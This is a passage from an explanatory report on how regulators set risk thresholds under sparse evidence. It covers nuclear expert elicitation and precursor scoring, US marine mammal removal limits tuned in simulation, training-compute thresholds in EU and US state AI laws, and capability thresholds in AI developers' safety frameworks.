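Fault trees still have gaps that component records cannot fill. In NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of five American nuclear plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission filled many of these gaps by structured expert elicitation, a set procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities. The questions included what loads hot gas would put on a containment building after a core melt, which nobody could test at full scale. The experts first trained in expressing uncertainty as probabilities and studied the evidence. They then gave their estimates separately, with reasons, and analysts averaged the estimates with equal weights.

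The study gave a distribution for each plant's core damage rate. The top of the central 90% range was 10 to 100 times the bottom, even before adding earthquakes and other external events. The Commission's policy is to compare the mean with its goals, and the possibility of a high rate can largely determine the mean. If an analyst thinks rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 are equally likely, the mean is about 1 in 2,000.

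Weighting experts equally treats a careful expert and an overconfident one alike. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed an alternative in which experts also answer "seed" questions from their field. The analyst knows or will soon learn the answers, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. With 20 questions, about two of the true answers should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's low-to-high range.

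An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by chance. An expert whose answers fall exactly as they should scores 1. An overconfident expert, with four true answers below the range, four above it and the rest evenly split within it, scores about 0.006. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, and the expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Even with twice the information score, the overconfident expert would have only about 1% of the other's weight. The analyst can also set a minimum calibration score and exclude anyone below it.

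The best evidence for the method comes from Cooke and Abigail Colson, who in 2017 examined 33 studies carried out since 2006. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of them when scored on the same seed questions used to set the weights. That test favours performance weighting, an objection the statistician Robert Clemen had raised to earlier comparisons. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weighting still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, and its calibration on new questions was somewhat worse than that of equal weighting.

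This evidence is respectable, but one of the method's developers produced it, and it covers only seed questions. An expert who predicts laboratory pressures well may be no better than others at predicting a core melt. Weighting also cannot help if every expert on the panel has overlooked the same danger.

To show when such judgment can be trusted, Lewis and colleagues compared it to betting odds at a racecourse, which are subjective probabilities but match the results very well over the long run. People who set odds see thousands of races, though, while experts on core melts have almost no results to learn from. Forecasters of AI progress can at least check themselves against benchmark scores.

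### Scoring near misses

Another way to learn more from a sparse accident record is to study precursors, lesser events that involve some of the same steps as a disaster. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains that a risk model can evaluate events and conditions that occurred, such as a broken emergency pump. The analyst treats the actual failure as certain and calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

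Suppose the invented reactor loses outside power and one generator does not start, but the other works. If generator failures are independent, the chance that this event would have ended in a core melt was 1% × 10%, or 1 in 1,000. With the common cause included, the second generator fails in about 11% of the cases in which the first does, so the estimated chance for the same event is about 1 in 90, eleven times as high.

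The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a precursor programme since 1979. It counts an event as a precursor if the calculated chance of core damage was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. The regulator can therefore count precursors even in years without an accident, and see which kinds of failure recur.

The Three Mile Island accident had a precursor. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators cut back the emergency cooling, as later happened at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the open valve after about twenty minutes. Nobody passed an effective warning to the operators in Pennsylvania. People who can act on a near miss have to hear about it, and an analyst needs a model of the disaster it nearly became in order to score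 it. This second requirement is also the main obstacle to treating AI incidents as precursors.

### Predictions and the record

By the end of 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. In March of that year, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The tsunami that followed flooded most of the plant's emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three cores melted. Flooding is a textbook example of a common cause, a single event that disables several backup systems at once. The plant's operator had put off measures against a large tsunami in 2008.

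The observed rate depends on what one counts:

| What counts as one event | Events | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Each melted core (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three at Fukushima) | 5 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Each accident | 3 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Each accident with a large release | 2 | 1 in 7,300 |

Accidents are a better unit than cores for testing the estimated rate. Counting cores matches the benchmark's unit, but the three at Fukushima are not independent evidence, because one wave caused them all. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the probability of three or more accidents in 14,500 reactor-years would be about 4%. At the benchmark rate of 1 in 10,000, it would be about 18%.

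Defenders of the older estimates reply that those estimates were for American reactors. Chernobyl, which exploded in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, had a very different design and no comparable containment. The United States had one core melt in about 3,700 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 17%, so the accident was not very surprising. Critics can answer that leaving out accidents with unusual causes will make any technology look safe. Some would also count partial melts at early prototype reactors.

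Some also argue that none of these averages describes today's reactors, because operators changed equipment and training after each accident. This is plausible, but estimates of how much safety improved come mostly from the same kind of model whose accuracy is in dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives an example of how much these models' estimates can change. Two plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, have the same design and owner. In the original calculations, an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, and in later ones it was twice as likely.

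The record therefore suggests that the 1975 estimate was too low for the world's reactors, perhaps by a factor of about four. It is unclear from the record whether the estimate was also too low for American reactors. This is a fairly good result for an estimate made before the first commercial core melt, and much better than experience alone could have given. But the engineers were studying a machine with known parts, most of which had failure records. A regulator trying to do the same for human influence over institutions would first have to draw the tree of possible failures, with little evidence about how its branches depend on each other.

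Fukushima also caused harm that the safety goals leave out. Radiation killed nobody promptly, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, and some land remained off limits for years. The 1986 limits cover only deaths, and the Commission set no objective for contaminated land or lost property. A plant could meet both limits and still have an appreciable risk of an accident that forces nearby towns to evacuate.

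## Limits on marine mammal deaths: a formula tuned in simulation

Whales, dolphins and seals die in fishing nets, in ropes and from ship strikes, and a population can decline for years before anyone is sure of it. The US Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 was meant to prevent this. Its first trigger required regulators to judge whether a population had fallen below the size at which it adds the most animals each year. *Incorporating Uncertainty into Management Models for Marine Mammals* (Taylor, 1999) explains that scientists could seldom estimate that size, so the rule led to few conservation measures.

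In 1994 Congress added a limit on deaths, the potential biological removal. NOAA Fisheries' *Glossary* gives its legal definition as the largest number of animals, not counting natural deaths, that people may remove from a population while allowing it to reach or stay at its "optimum sustainable population". This is a range from the size at which the population adds the most animals to the largest size its habitat can support. Regulators can calculate the limit for a population that has never collapsed, even if they do not know whether it is growing or shrinking.

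### The formula and its defaults

Congress wrote the formula into the law:

Limit = minimum population × ½ × maximum growth rate × recovery factor

The maximum growth rate is the yearly growth of a small population with plenty of food and space. Few populations have a measured rate, so the National Marine Fisheries Service, the federal agency that manages most marine mammals, uses defaults of 4% for whales, dolphins and manatees and 12% for seals, sea lions and sea otters. Bettridge (2023) explains in *Guidelines for Preparing Stock Assessment Reports* that cautious defaults should lie near the bottom of the range of measured or theoretical values. According to Taylor, the data came from recovering populations, so the rule draws on the history of how fast animals recovered, not on the warning signs before a collapse.

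The simplest population model shows why the formula halves the growth rate. In that model, the growth rate falls in a straight line from its maximum, when animals are few, to zero at the carrying capacity, the largest number the habitat can support. A whale population that can grow by at most 4% a year therefore grows by 2% at half the carrying capacity. If people kill 2% a year, the population stays at that size, which in this model is also the bottom of the optimum range.

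The recovery factor, which the law sets between 0.1 and 1, lowers the limit further. At 0.5, people may kill 1% a year and the population settles at three quarters of its carrying capacity. The default is 0.1 for endangered populations and 0.5 for threatened, depleted or unknown ones. As a precaution, scientists treat every population as unknown until they have evidence otherwise, and can then raise the factor.

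The minimum population is a deliberately low reading of a survey. Nobody can count every whale, so scientists estimate the total from a sample. The coefficient of variation (CV) expresses the uncertainty of that estimate as a fraction of the estimate itself. The guidelines set the minimum at the 20th percentile, a value that the true number has roughly an 80% chance of exceeding:

Minimum population = estimate ÷ exp(0.842 × √ln(1 + CV²))

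The 0.842 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 20th percentile. If the estimate is 10,000 whales, the maximum growth rate is 4% and the recovery factor is 0.5, a CV of 0.3 gives a minimum population of 7,810 and a limit of 7,810 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 78 deaths a year. Raising the CV to 0.8 lowers the limit to 55.

| CV of the estimate | Minimum population | Limit, factor 0.1 | Limit, factor 0.5 | Limit, factor 1 |
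|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect count) | 10,000 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 7,810 | 16 | 78 | 156 |
| 0.8 | 5,531 | 11 | 55 | 111 |

Worse data therefore lower the limit. If a better survey cut the CV from 0.8 to 0.3, a fishing industry's limit would rise from 55 deaths to 78, even if the population estimate stayed at 10,000. Under a rule that used the best estimate, the industry would not gain from a more precise survey in this way. Such a rule would also protect poorly known populations less well, as Taylor points out, because a noisy survey is more likely to greatly overestimate the population.

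### Choosing the settings by simulation

The 20th percentile and the recovery factors came from tests on simulated populations. *Managing Populations Under the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1994* (Wade 1994), a preliminary report from a federal fisheries laboratory, describes the method. Each population had a carrying capacity of 10,000 and started at 30% or 60% of it. Every four years, the computer simulated a survey by drawing a random estimate around the true number, with a coefficient of variation of 0.2 or 0.8, and calculated a new limit. Each year it added growth and subtracted a random number of deaths that averaged the limit. It ran each trial for 100 years and repeated it 1,000 times.

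Wade required at least 95% of the histories to end the century in the optimum range. He also required populations that began at the bottom of the range to have at least a 95% chance of being in it after 20 years. He first assumed unbiased data, set the recovery factor to 1 and tried lower and lower percentiles. The 20th percentile was low enough in every case.

An earlier proposal had used the 2.5th percentile with a recovery factor of 0.5, which left nearly all simulated populations well above the bottom of the range. For 10,000 whales and a CV of 0.8, it would have allowed 25 deaths instead of 55. Wade wanted settings that met the goal while restricting fisheries less. The simulation showed how much of the earlier caution was unnecessary, which a regulator could not have known by simply choosing cautious settings.

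He next tested six ways in which the data could be wrong:

- actual deaths are twice the estimate;
- the survey puts the population at twice its true size;
- the assumed growth rate is twice the true one;
- the survey is much less precise than scientists think;
- deaths vary four times as much from year to year as assumed;
- surveys take place every eight years instead of every four.

The straight-line model shows why a recovery factor of about 0.5 is enough for the first of these. If the count is perfect, the factor is 1 and people kill twice as many whales as they record, then deaths recorded as 2% a year are really 4%. That equals the whales' maximum growth rate, so the population declines towards zero. A factor of 0.5 brings true deaths back to 2% and holds the population at half its carrying capacity. It offsets a twofold error in the count or the growth rate in the same way. But Wade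 tested the errors one at a time, and two of them together would raise deaths to 4% again.

The result also depends on the growth curve. Wade's 1994 report recommended 0.5 for seals but 0.65 for whales and dolphins. It assumed that growth stays fast for longer than in the straight-line model, so that a population adds the most animals at about 60% of its carrying capacity. If deaths are double the estimate and the count is perfect, a factor of 0.65 leaves whales at about 64% of carrying capacity on that curve, which is within the optimum range. In the straight-line model it leaves them at 35%, well below the range. The guidelines now use 0.5 for both groups, citing Wade's final analysis of 1998, and Taylor puts the bottom of the range at 50%. The old trigger failed because scientists could seldom tell at what size a population adds the most animals. The new trigger does not require them to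 measure this for each population, but they still have to assume a value in the simulation.

For endangered species, Wade used a different test, which required that deaths caused by people not lengthen recovery by more than 10%, again with 95% probability. A factor of 0.15 was enough to meet it, and the official default is stricter, at 0.1.

This procedure replaces the crisis record with a model of how the population changes and an agreed definition of failure. That definition is a political choice, as is the 95% figure. Taylor considers it an advantage that people who dislike a limit must openly disagree with the goal. It is unclear whether anyone can model dependence on AI well enough to use this procedure.

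Species Unite's *Demand That Congress Defend the Marine Mammal Protection Act*, a campaign page, describes a bill from Representative Nick Begich of Alaska that would replace the standard of "maximum productivity" with "continued survival". Someone would have to define survival as a number before anyone could tune a rule to it. If lawmakers chose a fifth of carrying capacity instead of half, then under the straight-line model people could kill 3.2% of the whales each year instead of 2%, before any safety margin.

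### What happened when deaths exceeded the limit

The agencies apply the formula to each stock, a group of animals that share an area and interbreed. Their first reports covered 153 stocks and gave limits for 89. Deaths exceeded the limit in 24 of those. Scientists already knew that some of these stocks, such as harbour porpoises in the Gulf of Maine, were at risk. Others, including sperm whales and several beaked whales, had received no attention before. Taylor reports that some of the greatest advances in knowledge since then have been about these rare and little-studied species.

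These 24 cases show that the rule can raise an alarm without proof of decline, but not that all 24 stocks were in danger. The limit contains safety margins, so deaths can exceed it while the stock remains healthy. For example, 120 deaths a year among the 10,000 whales would be well above the limit of 78, but a steady loss of 1.2% a year would leave the population at 70% of its carrying capacity in the straight-line model. Regulators accept such false alarms because they cannot tell in advance which stocks have accurate data.

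When deaths exceed the limit, the stock becomes "strategic", but this does not automatically restrict fishing. Scientists first check whether better data would change the result. If fisheries are a significant cause of the deaths, a team of fishers, environmentalists, officials and scientists recommends ways to bring deaths down to the limit, with a target of 14 months after the stock's report is final. A second trigger is 10% of the limit, or about 8 deaths a year in the example. Commercial fishing deaths at or below that level count as insignificant.

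In Wade's simulations, deaths averaged the limit, so his 95% figure applies only where people keep to the limit. They have not kept to it for the North Atlantic right whale. Species Unite puts the remaining population at about 360, for which the default settings would allow at most 0.7 deaths a year. According to NHPR's *House votes to extend regulatory pause on lobster fishery* (2026), Kathleen Collins of the International Fund for Animal Welfare says entanglement has injured or killed 31 right whales since 2022. Besides deaths, only injuries that are more likely than not to be fatal count towards the limit. But if even one in five of the 31 cases counted, entanglement alone would have exceeded it.

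Congress can postpone the response to a warning even when it is as clear as the formula can make it, as it is for right whales. In September 2026 the House voted to extend a moratorium on new rules for lobster and crab gear by seven years. The current moratorium has more than two years left, and the bill has gone to the Senate. A Massachusetts lobsterman told NHPR that earlier rulings had made him fear for his business, and that he could now breathe.

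### Old counts and unseen deaths

Because a factor of 0.5 passed the test with surveys eight years apart, scientists can normally use a count for eight years without adjusting it. After that they should allow for changes in the population since the survey, for example by projecting a range of possible growth rates forward. This usually lowers the minimum population. If they have no reliable basis for a projection, the minimum becomes unknown and the limit is "undetermined", which Bettridge explicitly says does not mean zero. Worse data therefore usually tighten the limit, but there is no limit when the data are too poor to support a projection.

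The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Guidelines for Assessing Marine Mammal Stocks* (2016) reported that outdated estimates affected an increasing number of stocks. As a partial remedy, the guidelines suggest working backwards from the deaths. If people kill 20 whales a year from a stock with no usable count, the limit would equal 20 at a minimum population of 2 × 20 ÷ (0.04 × 0.5), or 2,000. If biologists think the actual minimum is probably lower than that, the stock is strategic. A stock also keeps its strategic status if the only change is that its count has expired.

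However, a stock with no information about deaths is not strategic on these grounds, even if it has a good count. The rule is cautious when the population size is uncertain, but not when the number of deaths is unknown. *Can we manage marine mammal bycatch effectively in low-data environments?* addresses the opposite case, in which there is no absolute count, and tests three methods from fisheries science that start from estimates of deaths.

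Taylor called the number of deaths the "most neglected parameter", especially in fisheries with many small boats. Outside fisheries with observers on board, officials often rely on counts of carcasses, most of which are never found. Searchers recover about 36% of dead North Atlantic right whales and fewer than 10% of dead common dolphins. For right whales, true deaths would be about 2.8 times the number found, which is more than the twofold error that Wade tested. The guidelines tell scientists to correct for unrecovered carcasses where they can, but most stocks have no estimate of the recovery rate.

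Fishers also have a motive to under-report, so the guidelines generally let officials use logbooks to show that deaths exceed the limit, but not that they fall below it. Where observers on some boats see no deaths, scientists should consider also reporting an upper bound, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

The way scientists draw the boundaries of a stock can hide a local decline. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 whales live in one bay and seldom mix with the rest, and nets there kill 40 a year. That is well below the limit of 78 for the whole coast. But it is 4% of the bay's whales, which equals their maximum possible growth rate, and a separate limit for the bay would be about 8. Taylor warned that many scientists were reluctant to draw boundaries without data, which in practice meant treating the animals as one large stock until somebody proved otherwise.

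The formula also assumes that a depleted population will grow once people stop killing too many animals. Some populations stay small or keep shrinking for other reasons, and their reports should state that keeping deaths below the limit may not be enough. Williams, Thomas and colleagues call for ways to set limits on pressures that harm animals without killing them in *Gauging allowable harm limits to cumulative, sub-lethal effects of human activities*. If noise or a shortage of prey stopped females from breeding, a whale population could disappear even if deaths stayed under the limit every year.

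## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Wade could test his limits on simulated whale populations, but lawmakers who wanted to single out the riskiest AI models had no such simulation and no past disasters to learn from. They chose training compute, which developers can estimate before a model exists. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of models above 10^26 FLOP.

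### Counting the operations

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

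Training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the European threshold and about a third of the American one.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of almost this size. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25, and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

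A regulator can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the fraction of that speed they achieved and the training time. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of top speed, they would need about 64 days to reach 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. They would pass 10^25 after 18 days and 10^26 after nearly six months. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, even when an outsider has to guess some of the inputs.

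The rules for what to count can matter more than arithmetic errors. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues count only that fraction. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, its training compute would fall to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds. If a developer combined ten models that had each taken 10^25 FLOP to train, Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest, 10^25, rather than the sum of 10^26. They admit that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute, but they have seen no evidence that anyone has.

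### What the thresholds trigger

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against cyberattack | Duties apply since August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | Report training, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
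| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a report on each new model, report safety incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents; large developers also file a disclosure statement and help pay for oversight | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
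| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar, with heavier duties for large developers | Enacted; framework duty starts on 1 January 2028 |

In the EU, the threshold creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable or influential. The American state laws have no equivalent way to cover a model below their threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is outside them however capable it is. Later training counts towards the total, so the model would exceed the threshold if its developer used another 2 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune it.

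These laws require large developers to write a safety framework that sets their own thresholds for what a model can do. Illinois uses the same $500 million revenue test as California and New York to decide which developers count as large, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales could therefore train a model above 10^26 operations and have to file only the basic reports. The test is a reasonable way to spare small firms paperwork, but low revenue doesn't make a developer's model safer.

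New York's original RAISE bill, published by the New York State Senate, came closer to measuring the scale of the project. It covered models above 10^26 FLOP whose compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can pass on much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The 2026 amendment replaced the compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. The new definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, do not mention distillation.

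### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

These laws contain no harm-based derivation of either number. The AI Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, present compute as an approximation of a model's capabilities and call for an initial threshold, but do not derive one. Erben and colleagues, working for the Commission's research centre, had to infer the reason, writing that lawmakers "likely" chose 10^25 to capture models at least as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting.

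That reading fits the Act's wording. A model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The definition compares models with each other, so a model can meet it without being dangerous. In its FAQ on the Act, the Commission also gives a precautionary reason, which is that nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above the threshold well enough.

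When negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, the EU's compute threshold fell just below the strongest known models and well above most others. OpenAI has never published the training compute of GPT-4, its strongest model at the time, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is plausible, since GPT-4 reportedly trained on about 25,000 older chips, which would need about three months at a third of their top speed to do that much computation. GPT-3, from 2020, used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

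The US threshold of 10^26 operations was about five times GPT-4's estimated training compute. Erben and colleagues report that the compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024, so the threshold was roughly one year's growth beyond GPT-4. No model was publicly known to have reached it when President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023. The order did not explain the number, but its level suggests that officials wanted to be told about the next generation of models and to exempt existing ones. The separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data reflected a specific danger, the design of pathogens, though the order did not explain that number either.

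California later used 10^26 as well. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But the law does not connect this definition to 10^26, and it contains no estimate of how likely a model trained with that much compute is to cause such an incident, or how much less likely one trained with 10^25 would be.

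The Basel Committee could check whether a credit-to-GDP gap of 2 percentage points had appeared early enough before known crises. In 2023 no AI model had caused a catastrophe on the scale these laws describe, so lawmakers could not compare missed crises and false alarms at thresholds of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. They could compare only how many models each threshold would cover. The thresholds are therefore better described as ways of choosing which developers to supervise than as estimates of the compute at which models become dangerous.

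### How the lines have aged

Many models soon exceed a threshold set near the largest existing ones. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed had passed 10^25 FLOP. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens more would probably do so within months. Erben and colleagues forecast the total at three dates up to August 2026, and their uncertainty ranges together spanned 25 to 2,007 models, which would make it hard for a regulator to plan its staffing.

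The number of models above the higher threshold, 10^26, is also expected to grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful exceed it now, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It does not name the analysts who made these projections, so the figures deserve some caution.

Training compute no longer ranks models correctly by capability, so the growing count is more than an administrative problem. Developers have made models more capable without a matching rise in training compute by improving algorithms and data, and by building "reasoning" models that do more computing while answering a question. The legal thresholds generally exclude the computing that a finished model does for its users.

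Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for the less capable GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI appears to have put more effort into the later stages of training, where extra compute was bringing larger gains. Epoch expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. Such a drop matters little if the threshold is far below what both models used, but a threshold between the two amounts could leave the stronger model unregulated and the weaker one regulated.

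The study by Erben and colleagues described an extreme version of this problem. If developers kept reusing the same base models and improving them with little extra compute, capabilities would grow while total compute barely changed, and compute thresholds would stop working. They saw no signs of this, but the experts' work for the Joint Research Centre ended in June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 weakens their reassurance, although one model does not show that capabilities have stopped tracking total compute, and its later training stages may also have used a lot of compute.

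### A first filter

Heim and Koessler make the main case for these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute is currently the best single measure for picking out models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can check it, for instance through the companies that rent out the chips. In their scheme, passing the threshold leads to notification and testing. The test results then inform the choice of safeguards, which they do not think compute should decide.

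Regulators can learn a model's training compute early, an advantage over the indicators that bank regulators use, which arrive late. Erben, Heim and colleagues estimate that a developer usually knows one to three weeks before the main training run that its model will cross the compute threshold. Training then takes two to six months, so a regulator can hear about a model well before anyone uses it. But the notice contains little about risk, because there is no trained model to test yet.

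Developers have a motive to underreport compute, just as fishers have a motive to underreport whale deaths. The study therefore recommends that developers submit both parameter-based and hardware-based estimates, so that a large difference between them would prompt questions. It also suggests investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, and protecting whistleblowers.

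Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Compute predicts fairly well how accurately a model guesses the next word, but much less well which abilities it will have. She also pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, from the year before, with about a fifth of the training compute by the formula above.

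Both sides accept that compute is an imperfect measure and disagree mainly about how much its errors matter. Falcon was an inefficient model by 2024, so the comparison shows that a fixed threshold will include some weak models and, as methods improve, miss stronger ones. It does not show that the strongest model of a given year is likely to be small. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore holds as long as regulators use the threshold to identify likely candidates for testing. Hooker's objection is stronger when the threshold also settles which models the law covers, as it does in the American state laws, where officials cannot add a capable model that falls below 10^26.

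Hooker suggested thresholds that change with the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk. Erben and colleagues considered a similar rule that would set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This threshold would update automatically, but developers could not plan for it, and a leading company could change it for everyone by choosing when to disclose a large run.

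### Which way to move the number

Compute thresholds are difficult to revise because there are good reasons both to raise and to lower them. A threshold meant to cover every model above a fixed level of ability has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to cover only the leading models of the day has to rise as developers spend more.

The two aims diverge quickly. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, though with a wide margin of error. Suppose that rate continues for three years and the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year:

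| Aim | Change in three years | Threshold, starting from 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the same level of ability | Falls to about 1/23 | About 4 × 10^23 |
| Cover the same leading group | Rises 64- to 125-fold | About 6 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 |

After only three years, the higher figure is more than a thousand times the lower one. Which to use depends on the purpose of the law, so measuring compute more precisely would not settle the choice. A model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after other models have surpassed it. Society may have built better defences by then, which would be a reason to let the threshold rise, but a regulator would need evidence of them.

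Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, with the aim of covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think the current threshold now covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also consider how many models the regulator has the staff to evaluate. That is a sensible way to use limited staff, but it means a regulator with twice the budget would get a lower threshold even if the danger were the same.

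The revision clauses also mostly target the leading group. Under Article 51, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the Commission must amend the threshold as technology develops, so that it reflects the state of the art. The Commission can do this without a new law, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. Yet Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. He described a tension between keeping up with the technology and giving companies predictable rules.

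California's definition of "frontier model" is slower to change. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust it, but legislators removed that power shortly before passing the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The Department of Technology must now recommend changes every year so that the term continues to mean a model at the frontier. It has to consider thresholds used elsewhere, the views of interested parties, and how easily developers and outsiders can tell who is covered, but it need not consider an estimate of the harm that models of different sizes could cause.

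The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the entry in California's register of agency reports, showed no filing as of August 2026. After receiving them, legislators would still have to change the law, and if the earlier trend holds, the largest training runs will grow four- or fivefold with each year of delay. SB 53's opening findings acknowledge one weakness of following the frontier, which is that models behind it may one day pose catastrophic risks and that this could require further legislation.

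New York gave the job to an office within its Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's banks. From 2028 the office must publish a yearly report that includes any recommended changes to the law. The office can issue rules to carry out the act and add reporting requirements, but the act's own definitions set the 10^26 figure.

### Harms that depend on use

Training compute measures how much computation went into making a model, so it doesn't show how many people later rely on it. The supplier in the tax authority example could run its system on a model below every threshold in the table. The American state laws would also exclude the resulting harm from their definition of catastrophe, because the loss of trained assessors over fifteen years is not a single incident.

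EU law can cover such harms more easily. Its definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on society as a whole, and one criterion for designating a model is its reach. The Act presumes high reach once a provider has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published a study of reach in the same collection as the one on compute. User numbers are a better indicator of dependence than FLOP, but the threshold would treat 10,000 firms that occasionally use a model to draft letters the same as 10,000 that could no longer operate without it.

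## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

California, New York and Illinois use training compute to decide which AI developers they regulate, but they let large developers decide which model abilities call for stronger protection. Developers set out these decisions in safety frameworks, their policies on severe risks. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer says it will add safeguards or stop work. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found twelve published frameworks and compared them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

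### From a scenario to a trigger

A developer begins with a harm, such as criminals breaking into many more companies' computer systems. It then identifies the ability a model would need to make this happen, such as carrying out a whole attack without an expert's help. Next it chooses a test of that ability and sets the score at which extra safeguards become necessary. Meta, for instance, starts from the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network and identifies the enabling ability as solving complex security exercises at a professional level.

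A capability threshold needs a safety margin because tests can miss what determined attackers could do with a model and other tools. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggest that a developer worried about expert-level ability might set the threshold halfway to that level. They have in mind especially models that anyone can download, since the developer cannot withdraw these later. For some risks, they would also ignore a model's built-in safeguards, because users can often get round them. They aim for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and do not say how to calculate the halfway point.

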